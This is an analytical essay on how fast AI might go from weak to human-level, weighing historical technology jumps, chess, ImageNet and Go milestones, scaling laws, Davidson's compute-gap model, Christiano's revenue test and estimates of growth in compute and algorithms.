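These examples show that good ideas can be simple and still take a long time to find. But hardly anyone was looking for a better suitcase, whereas thousands of well-paid people are looking for better AI algorithms. The mathematical examples are closer to the case of AI, because clever people tried hard and failed, and they also suggest the wait could be very long. Byrnes himself says people have spent decades and billions of dollars working on the brain's algorithm.

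A commenter on the essay offers a different explanation, that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime used to cost too much. The commenter estimates that a lifetime of human thought takes around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030. More people can now afford to test new algorithms at that scale. The commenter gives about a 20% chance of human-level AI within ten years even if progress on language models stalls.

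This explanation fits Byrnes's own estimate less well. At the same price, 2 × 10²² FLOP cost about $13,000 in 2025, which a university laboratory can easily afford. If training takes so little compute, a lack of hardware can't have been the main obstacle for some time, and the missing insight must be hard to find. If training takes much more, the surplus of compute is smaller than he thinks.

AI Impacts considers a similar argument, that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm whose discovery would cause a sudden jump. It lists some reasons to believe this, such as evolution having found intelligence fairly quickly. But people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps more often than others.

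### How often technology jumps

The main source on how rare such jumps are is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020. The researchers collected records of technological progress, extended each earlier trend, and measured how many years ahead of the trend a new result was. Suppose the record is 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later an invention reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the invention is 95 years early. The group called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress and moderate if it was worth 10 to 100.

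AI Impacts (2019) began with around ninety suggested cases of abrupt change, many of them from answers to questions it posted on Facebook and Quora. It investigated 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridges to explosives, and found that 20 of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. Many of these jumps departed from trends too irregular to extrapolate. Only ten events caused a large jump that clearly broke with the earlier trend, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

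That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found 12 with jumps that its author considered big. The author assumes that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%.

Measuring a jump in AI by the years of earlier progress it equals makes it look smaller than it is, because AI improves so quickly. After six years of threefold annual improvement, the middle of Cotra's distribution is roughly 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, about two billion times Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP. A cut of that size equals about twenty years of progress at that rate, so it would be only a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition.

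Including moderate jumps doesn't change the base rate much, though. AI Impacts counts 14 large jumps that clearly broke a trend, or 20 jumps including moderate ones, and found about one such large jump per thousand years in each trend. At similar rates, AI would have a few per cent chance of a clear jump of either size within Byrnes's upper limit of 25 years. This figure is rough, because some of the trends cover thousands of years in which very little happened, and a busy modern field could well have jumps more often.

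The circumstances of the jumps matter as well as their number. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the most extreme case, nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered physical process that works only above a critical mass, and by the time scientists understood that this was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. Byrnes also uses this example, because ignorance of the brain might now be delaying AI as ignorance of nuclear physics delayed the chain reaction. But it took an enormous project to make this breakthrough, since the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

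The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a better match for his claim that a new approach will look irrelevant until it is nearly finished. Grace explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't fly the 1,600 miles needed. The first one that could made the crossing about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. This is a sudden leap on a graph of crossing times, but anyone who had followed the progress of aeroplanes could have predicted it. A new kind of AI might likewise improve for years in a niche and then overtake language models all at once. People would be less likely to be surprised if someone had been following its progress in that niche.

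### Chess, image recognition and Go

Earlier AI milestones provide a more direct test. If undiscovered algorithms that need little compute are common, the first program to reach a milestone should often need much less compute than the largest machines of its time can supply. If they are rare, the first success should come on very large machines, and the compute required should fall gradually afterwards.

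| Milestone | Hardware of the first success | Larger hardware at the time | Later fall in the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats the chess champion, 1997 | 30 processors and 480 special chess chips | Nothing comparable for chess | 100 to 1,000 times in about two decades |
| AlexNet wins an image recognition contest, 2012 | Two consumer graphics cards | A supercomputer with over 18,000 graphics chips | Perhaps 1,000 times in seven and a half years |
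| AlphaGo beats a top Go professional, 2016 | 48 of Google's AI chips during play | Google's other data centres | 12 times for play by late 2017 |

Chess fits the idea of a large compute surplus worst. According to Coding Horror's *Chess*, the machines that led to Deep Blue went from 50,000 positions per second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997, a 4,000-fold increase. IBM won by pushing hardware to the limit. Progress had also been slow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* found that chess programs had entered the range of human ability by 1957 at the latest, and they took another forty years to beat the champion.

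Stockfish needs about 68 million instructions per second to reach Kasparov's rating of 2,850, and the 1994 486 processor in hippke's comparison managed about 70 million. Stockfish reaches about 3,000 on an ordinary PC from 1997, according to the follow-up *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. However, the test program used a gigabyte of memory, which hippke admits was almost unheard of in a 486.

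So there was a surplus of computing power of two to three orders of magnitude in 1997, but programmers took about two decades to find all of it. hippke doubts that the total will ever exceed three orders, because no algorithm can do much on a very slow machine. Newer chess programs based on neural networks needed no less computing power on old hardware. One of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s processor. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts examined a rating list that compares programs on standard computers and found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018.

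AlexNet is a much better example of a surplus. This neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest after training on two graphics cards made for video games. In the same year, Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened Titan, a supercomputer with more than 18,000 graphics chips. Few people could have trained one network on so many chips at the time, but the hardware existed, and almost nobody was using it for neural networks. Researchers had lacked the software and the large set of labelled photographs. At the pace of improvement that Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, matching AlexNet took about a thousandth as much compute by early 2020.

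Even so, AlexNet didn't cause the explosion that a large surplus is supposed to make possible. AI Impacts found that AlexNet's error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend, although the trend came from only two earlier years of contest results. Researchers spent the following decade learning to use much bigger machines and collecting the data for them. AlexNet couldn't help with this work because it could only label pictures. A human-level system could help, so it might use up the same surplus much faster.

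Go is harder to classify. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 ran on 48 of Google's AI chips, far more than a hobbyist could afford but a tiny fraction of what Google owned. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, was much stronger in 2017 and needed only four. A twelvefold reduction in a year and a half is fast, but far smaller than a factor of 50,000. Nobody seems to have settled whether AlphaGo was a real break in the trend. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes an AI Impacts list that describes Go, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check, and AI Impacts says it has not investigated similar claims about AlphaZero.

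AlphaGo Zero also passed the best human players quickly. Greenblatt notes in his exchange with Byrnes that one training run went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best player at hour 15 to above the best at hour 40, with less than three times as much total compute. He warns that such figures can exaggerate the speed, since the final version used a larger network and trained for much longer. He also suspects that the original AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games, improved more slowly through the same range.

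Byrnes compares today's language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played well but not at the top, and the future algorithm he expects to AlphaGo and its successors. He calls the analogy imperfect, and Greenblatt thinks it instead suggests that language models should take over a substantial part of human work before the new approach arrives. A large company with a great deal of compute would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, as DeepMind did in Go.

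## How much compute separates weak AI from human-level AI

AlphaGo Zero went from strong amateur play to beating every human in about a day, but Go is a single game. Paid work consists of many different tasks, and AI may need far more compute for some than for others. If running a company takes 10,000 times as much compute as translating a manual, human level spans a wide range of compute, and takeoff lasts as long as developers take to cross that range.

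### Scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. Researchers measure how badly a model does this by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. As training compute *C* grows, the loss *L* falls along a smooth curve:

*L* = *L*₀ + *a* · *C*⁻ᵇ

The floor *L*₀ is there because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit *a* and *b* to the results of training runs. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the name "scaling laws" for such curves to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues.

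Suppose the floor is 1.7, *b* is 0.05, and a model trained with 10²³ FLOP has a loss of 2.7, which is 1.0 above the floor. Ten times as much compute multiplies the part above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. With 10,000 times as much, the loss is

1.7 + 1.0 × 10^(−0.05 × 4) = 2.33.

The probability that the model typically gives to the right word has risen from about 7% to about 10%. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes a million times as much compute. These numbers are invented, but they show how slowly the loss falls. The formula doesn't show what a model with a loss of 2.33 can do.

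Loss carries some information about ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same collection of text have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their designs differ. But the relationship between loss and ability varies greatly between tasks, and on some tasks a lower loss comes with worse results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found in existing data that task performance closely followed a straight-line trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

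*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Krajewski and colleagues, which found that accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute under controlled conditions. Outside such conditions, developers also improve their models through post-training, which can change performance a great deal without changing the compute used in the main training run.

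Long tasks are one reason a smooth loss curve can hide a sudden gain in usefulness. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 1% of the time. The completion rate rises to 12% at 90% accuracy per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore turn a product that is useless for the whole task into a good one.

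Sudden jumps in AI's ability to do individual tasks may average out across the whole economy. If every task becomes possible at a different level of compute, the share of work that AI can do rises gradually. The speed of takeoff then depends on how widely those levels are spread.

### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Davidson measures this difference by the "effective FLOP gap", which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily do 20% of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, but in his summary for Open Philanthropy, he considers anything from about one to about eight plausible. In his central scenario, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10³² FLOP to train AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP to train AI that can readily do all of them.

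The choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought that AI could pass 5% through one or two isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, and that by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

The table shows the evidence he used in his full *Takeoff speeds report*, with the weight he gave each kind on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
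| Differences in compute between kinds of task | About 5, at least 3 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | About 5, at least 4 | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability among animals | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Time the system waits for feedback in training | More than 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than the other evidence suggests | 4 |

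The first row is based mainly on evidence from language models. An extrapolation from the scores of OpenAI's GPT models suggested that they would need about four orders of magnitude less compute to master the easiest of a set of tests than the hardest. Davidson subtracted one order of magnitude because training methods had since become more efficient, and added two because paid work varies more than written tests do. He also compared AlphaStar with GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series. The two networks were similar in size, but training AlphaStar took about 20,000 times as much compute. If AI can learn some jobs the way GPT-1 learned and others only the way AlphaStar learned, the compute gap between weak AI and human-level AI is wide.

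To estimate progress within one kind of task, he looked at the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. He guessed that two more steps of that size would take a model from doing 20% of language work to doing all of it. The figure for Go is much smaller. The best player is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Each doubling of AlphaGo's training compute added 300 to 700 points, so covering that range would take four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude.

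Comparing humans with chimpanzees also suggests a small gap. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and Davidson allows another factor of three for its better "software". Together these correspond to a model about ten times as large. Such a model learns best from ten times as much data, so training it takes 100 times as much compute, a gap of two orders of magnitude. If one counts only the learning an animal does in its lifetime, the gap is one order of magnitude. Comparing humans with rats gives a larger gap, four to six orders of magnitude, on the generous assumption that rats bred for the purpose could do 20% of human cognitive work.

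Differences among people give a similar result. Studies suggest that a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. Making a brain ten times as large takes 24 such increases, which add up to about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. This calculation extends the trend far beyond any measured brain. It also treats intelligence as a single quantity. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in her head, and Davidson thinks such uneven strengths make the estimates from biological comparisons too low.

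The strongest argument for a small gap is that weaker AI may be hard to use in practice. An AI that can write a presentation from a well-formatted plan is of little use if nobody produces plans in that format. Companies usually take decades to reorganize work around a new machine, and a fast takeoff wouldn't give them that long. Most partial automation might therefore come only shortly before full automation.

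Davidson also used the requirement to set an upper limit on the gap, which can't be larger than the distance between the requirement and the largest system that falls short of the 20% mark. When he wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so with a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP the limit was nearly 12 orders of magnitude. Training runs have since grown and algorithms have improved, and the largest models of 2026 correspond to almost 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If those models are still below the 20% mark, the limit for the same requirement has fallen to about six orders, and a gap of eight is possible only if the requirement is at least 10³⁸ FLOP. If they have already passed the mark, this limit doesn't apply.

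### From the gap to a number of years

The time needed to cross the gap is its size divided by the speed at which effective compute grows. At 1.18 orders a year, the rate in the earlier example of smooth progress, the results are:

- 1 / 1.18 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months, for a gap of one order
- 4 / 1.18 ≈ 3.4 years for a gap of four
- 8 / 1.18 ≈ 6.8 years for a gap of eight

In all of these cases, AI takes over tasks one after another, without a jump, in an order people can follow. Even so, in the first case it goes from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in less than a year.

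Davidson assumed slower growth of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so crossing his best-guess gap would take eight years. A more careful model of investment raised this to about 12 years. Adding AI's own contribution to research and the economy lowered it to five. He then ran the model many times with different values for each uncertain input. The median result was three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

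The median fell below five years partly because the gap cannot be wide if the requirement is low. Davidson's best guess for the gap is two to three orders of magnitude if human-level AI needs 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and five to six if it needs 10³⁸ or more. Developers would also cross the gap faster if the requirement were low, because their largest training runs would still use a small share of the world's chips and could grow quickly just by using a larger share.

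Considering only continuous progress, Davidson gave odds of about 15% that takeoff would last less than one year and 60% that it would last less than five. Including the possibility of sudden jumps, he gave about 25% to less than one year. Both estimates assume a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP. With a median of 10³¹, which was still more than three million times the largest training run of the time, he would have given about 40% to less than one year. So takeoff can be fast even when the requirement is far above supply. The shortage delays the start, but once supply has caught up, the speed depends on the compute gap between weak and human-level AI and on how fast effective compute is growing by then.

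The size of the gap also affects what a sudden discovery would do. An algorithm that cuts the compute needed to learn every task by a factor of 100 would move AI two orders of magnitude along the scale, which is half of a four-order gap. The improvement would be startling, but AI still couldn't do much of the work. A discovery on the scale Byrnes expects would be far larger than any plausible gap, so it would take AI past the 20% mark and the 100% mark in the same training run.

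### What ten times as much compute buys

Greenblatt estimated how much better AI gets with each tenfold increase in effective compute. His estimate applies after AI can do all AI research by itself, and to increases that come from better algorithms rather than more chips. He thinks each tenfold increase would then allow three times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast, with skill about 1.2 standard deviations higher within a profession.

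A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the middle ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and someone five above is roughly the best of all. So going from the median professional to the best in the world takes

5 / 1.2 ≈ 4.2 orders of magnitude,

or about three and a half years at 1.18 orders a year. This is close to Davidson's four orders, but the two figures measure different things. Greenblatt's is the distance between an ordinary and an outstanding member of one profession. Davidson's is the distance between the easier fifth of all work and the rest.

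Greenblatt based his figure partly on school and university exams, for which the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, did about one standard deviation better, though the gain ranged from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.9 in calculus. OpenAI's reasoning models also gained about one standard deviation in programming contests with each version. Brain size would imply a gain of perhaps two to six standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, and AlphaGo Zero would imply two to four. Greenblatt gives these two comparisons less weight. He says his estimate has huge error bars, and he expects a smaller gain per tenfold increase at the present level of AI.

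One of Greenblatt's readers added a test of practical virology questions that human experts have also taken. GPT-4 Turbo scored better than 43% of the experts, and OpenAI's o3, released less than two years later, scored better than 94%. On this one skill, AI moved up the expert range by about 0.9 standard deviations a year.

### The short step from apes to humans

Yudkowsky expects the gap between weak AI and human-level AI to be much smaller than four orders of magnitude of compute. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of his debate with Christiano, the main example is again the chimpanzee. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each involved about four times as many neurons, but chimpanzees are only somewhat cleverer than rhesus monkeys, while humans developed language, mathematics and spaceships. AI progress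 might likewise produce useful toys and specialized systems for decades, until somebody completes the set of abilities that general intelligence requires.

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving in forests, not for being good at technology, so a few simple changes that would have made them much better at science could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally hires some salespeople, sales rise from almost nothing to millions, because nobody had been trying to sell the products before. AI companies are always trying to improve their products, so if a simple change would make the products ten times as useful, the companies would make it.

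Yudkowsky agreed that the path of AI should look at least somewhat different, since developers select for generality and evolution didn't. But he pointed out that the brains people evolved for chipping flint and outwitting each other were general enough to build nuclear plants, without any further evolution. He saw no reason to be confident that an AI with most of the depth of human thought but a tenth of the impact will come before human-level AI.

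Christiano explains in his reply why the ape comparison is weak evidence for a jump, and Alexander concluded that it deserves little weight. It is somewhat better evidence for a small gap, since it shows that a modest increase in brain size was enough to get from apes to humans. But a gap of one to two orders of magnitude would take 10 to 20 months to cross if effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. The ape comparison supports a takeoff of weeks only if effective compute also grows much faster than that, or if an algorithm makes a large difference all at once.

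### The record up to late 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI reports scores of about 126 for GPT-4 in 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in 2025, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This looks like continuous progress, with no leap of the kind Yudkowsky describes. But the points don't correspond to any fixed amount of work, so nobody can say how many remain before human level.

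METR's time horizons are easier to interpret, because they measure software tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later corrected the values for recent models down by up to 20%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was at least 16 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current test has too few long tasks, so its measurements no longer show whether progress is speeding up.

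The horizons are also weak evidence about work other than software. Even within software, an employee who fails half of her two-day assignments does the job less well than a skilled person. Time horizons at higher success rates are shorter.

Other results also show that AI systems' skills are uneven. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics, according to a September 2026 report by QbitAI. A year earlier, the best systems had solved about 5% of that tier. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

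Whether a model looks human-level can also depend on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparisons, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. OpenAI says Astra has exhausted the test. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disputes that it is.

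By the standard of doing nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people, the sceptics have the better case. Current systems outdo most mathematicians on hard problems but can't finish an acceptable research paper, so they don't yet meet that standard. This unevenness also counts against the very small gaps that biology suggests, since chimpanzees don't surpass people at mathematics while lagging behind them at everything else. AI seems to cross the human range in a single skill, such as virology, within a few years. But it starts crossing at different times for different skills, so the gap for all cognitive work together is wider than the gap for any one skill.

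### Christiano's revenue test

In 2023 Christiano proposed a way to learn about takeoff speed from how much AI systems earn. On his view of slow takeoff, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, they will earn less, but its supporters don't say how much less. He assumed that their expectations are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million to $10 trillion. The low end corresponds roughly to ten people in a basement, and the high end is just short of a slow takeoff.

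The range covers six orders of magnitude. When AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year without a takeoff, four of the six have gone by, so the fast view had given this outcome a probability of only one third. The slow view had treated it as practically certain. The evidence therefore favours slow takeoff by a factor of

1 / (1 − 4/6) = 3.

Someone who began with even odds should now give slow takeoff 75%.

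The accounts Anthropic published for its November 2026 share sale make the test possible. The company's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). It was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). By the end of October, revenue was running at $81 billion a year, up $10 billion in a month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

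OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. None of the 2026 figures is audited, and a yearly rate only projects recent sales forward, so the table's result is rough.

| Yearly AI revenue | Share of the range used up | Factor in favour of slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, Christiano's guess for 2023 | 33% | 1.5 |
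| $81 billion, Anthropic alone | 65% | 2.9 |
| $151 billion, Anthropic and OpenAI | 70% | 3.3 |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 |

The uncertainty about OpenAI hardly affects the result, because the test works in orders of magnitude. The result depends more on the range Christiano assumed. He was willing to raise its upper end to $100 trillion, in which case $100 billion would favour slow takeoff by a factor of 2.3.

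Revenue may not keep rising through the rest of the range. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss. Its revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, down from about 140% the quarter before. Still, at 47% a quarter, Anthropic's revenue would grow from $81 billion to $10 trillion in a little over three years, though no company of this size has ever kept up that rate for so long.

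Byrnes, who expects a fast takeoff, rejects the test because he doesn't count language models as early versions of human-level AI. His view therefore implies nothing about how much they will earn. He compares it to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict how quickly tritium decays. It would be wrong to assume that physicists who believe in the law consider every rate of decay equally likely, and then to count the measured rate against them.

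He adds that nobody could sensibly have expected AI revenue to stop below $1 billion. Translation alone is an industry of about $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. He thinks language models might become as important as the internet and then level off, without changing how the final takeoff goes.

Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed implies something about earlier systems. If language models transform the world before Byrnes's kind of AI exists, takeoff was slow, whatever comes later. So Byrnes has to believe language models will level off somewhere, and Christiano asked where. A plateau at $1 trillion is possible, but he saw no principled reason why they could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

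Both have a point. The factor of three assumes an even spread of expectations that few supporters of fast takeoff would accept. If someone always expected ordinary AI to earn at least $10 billion a year, and spread her expectations evenly across the orders of magnitude from there to $10 trillion, then reaching $100 billion rules out only a third of her range and counts against her by a factor of 1.5. It doesn't yet count against someone who expected a plateau between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, but the next few years could refute that prediction.

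The test can also never provide evidence for a fast takeoff, as Christiano admits, because low revenue so far is compatible with both views. Yudkowsky would also discount the test because he expects regulators to keep AI out of much of the economy, so revenue may be a poor measure of what the systems can do. Davidson estimates that AI that could readily do 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, more than three times what Anthropic and OpenAI together seem to earn. Taken literally, that puts today's AI far below the 20% mark. But customers often pay much less for AI's work than a person would have charged, and most companies have barely begun to reorganise around AI, so the systems of 2026 could be much closer to the mark than their revenue suggests.

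## How fast compute is growing and when growth may slow

A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute human-level AI needs can still estimate how likely developers are to reach that amount in a given year. The chance is

orders of magnitude crossed that year × probability per order.

The earlier example spread probability evenly over 15 orders of magnitude, so each has a probability of 1/15, or 6.7%. If effective compute grows fifteenfold in a year, it crosses 1.18 orders, and the chance is 1.18 / 15 ≈ 8%. If it only doubles, it crosses 0.3 orders, and the chance is 2%.

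After taking account of the models of 2025 and 2026, the same forecaster gave a probability of about 14% to each of the six orders of magnitude just above the available compute. A year of fast growth then has a 16% chance of bringing human-level AI, and a year of slow growth has a 4% chance. These percentages depend on her distribution, but in both cases a fast year is about four times as likely as a slow one to bring it, because compute grows through about four times as many orders of magnitude.

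### Shulman's argument about the present decade

Carl Shulman, whose 2010 paper with Sandberg compared the cases where hardware or software arrives last, used this reasoning in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He pointed out that the compute used for machine learning had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude, perhaps 24, since the early 1950s. A little over half of that growth came between 1952 and 2010. If the total was 24 orders of magnitude, the pace rose from about 0.2 orders a year before 2010 to nearly 0.9 afterwards.

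Shulman then set rough limits on the computation needed to build human-level AI. He doubted that the amount a fruit fly's brain does in a minute would be enough, and his upper limit was the amount done by evolution. In the 2000s he would have spread his probability fairly evenly between limits like these, with some at each of 10²⁵, 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations.

He expected developers to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude of compute within about ten years. He therefore gave human-level AI about a 50% chance of arriving in that decade, assuming it is possible at all. The rapid progress of language models made him more confident.

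The argument assumes that compute is what developers lack, but it doesn't require any knowledge of how human-level AI would work. If Byrnes is right that language models lack the right algorithm, how quickly researchers find new ideas matters more, though extra compute lets them test more of those ideas.

The argument also depends on continued growth in effective compute. In the example, 12 orders of magnitude remain after the failed attempts so far. Crossing half of them takes about five years if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, but 20 years if it doubles each year.

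### Spending, chips and algorithms

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Developers have done this partly by spending more and partly by buying better chips. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Together these give 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, which is consistent with the estimated fivefold growth. The table adds the figure used earlier for improvement in algorithms, which is threefold a year.

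| Source of growth | Growth per year | Orders per year | Chance of reaching the requirement per year, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5 times | 0.54 | 3.6% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 0.17 | 1.2% |
| Algorithms | 3 times | 0.48 | 3.2% |
| All three | 15.6 times | 1.19 | 8.0% |

Spending provides nearly half of the total and is the part that can't keep growing at this rate for long. Better chips contribute the least. Their performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

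Growth in training compute may already have slowed. At fivefold growth per year, training compute would have risen from Grok 4's level to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year later, but informal guesses for Claude Mythos, which came a year after Grok 4, are only 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the fivefold trend is less well supported for 2026 than for the years up to early 2025.

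The chip industry is growing more slowly than the largest training runs did. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

### The dispute over algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. In 2024 Anson Ho and others analysed hundreds of language models and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) explains that they measured performance by how well the models predicted two standard collections of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares their estimate with a guess of about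 fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and with an estimate of about threefold a year that researchers derived from falling prices.

A newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to find out how much capability rises with compute alone. Within each family, the models differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the best models at each date, better algorithms added about 0.297 points a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore

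e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times.

The range is wide, from 1 to 50 times, mainly because the three families give different results. The two older ones imply savings of 4 to 5 times a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 figure less but found no strong reason to exclude it. For the models with the most efficient algorithms, which were not always the most capable, they estimated about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

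MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, measures something slightly different. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the falling compute. The average of these lines, using subjective weights, is a fall of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60 times. In the paper's forum discussion, a commenter objected that this result is mostly due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with much less.

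Despite this objection, the figure may still describe what happens after someone reaches a new level. Later developers can copy known techniques and train on the first model's output. If the first human-level system took 10²⁷ FLOP and the requirement fell 60-fold in a year, a developer a year later would need less compute than GPT-4 did. Until someone reaches human level, there is no human-level system to copy, so the estimates for the best models are a better guide.

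The table shows the yearly chance of reaching the requirement under each estimate, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year and that the requirement is equally likely to fall in any of 15 orders of magnitude. One of the estimates is from Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the historical gains by experiment.

| Estimate | What it measures | Algorithmic gain per year | Chance per year |
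|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Known innovations, extrapolated to large training runs | 2.1 times | 7% |
| Ho and others, 2024 | Prediction of standard texts | 2.8 times | 8% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6 times | 10% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most efficient models | 9 times | 11% |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 60 times | 16% |

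The highest estimate is almost 30 times the lowest, but it gives only a little more than twice the yearly chance. This is because the chance depends on the logarithm of the gain, and the growth of physical compute is the same in every row.

### Algorithms that need scale

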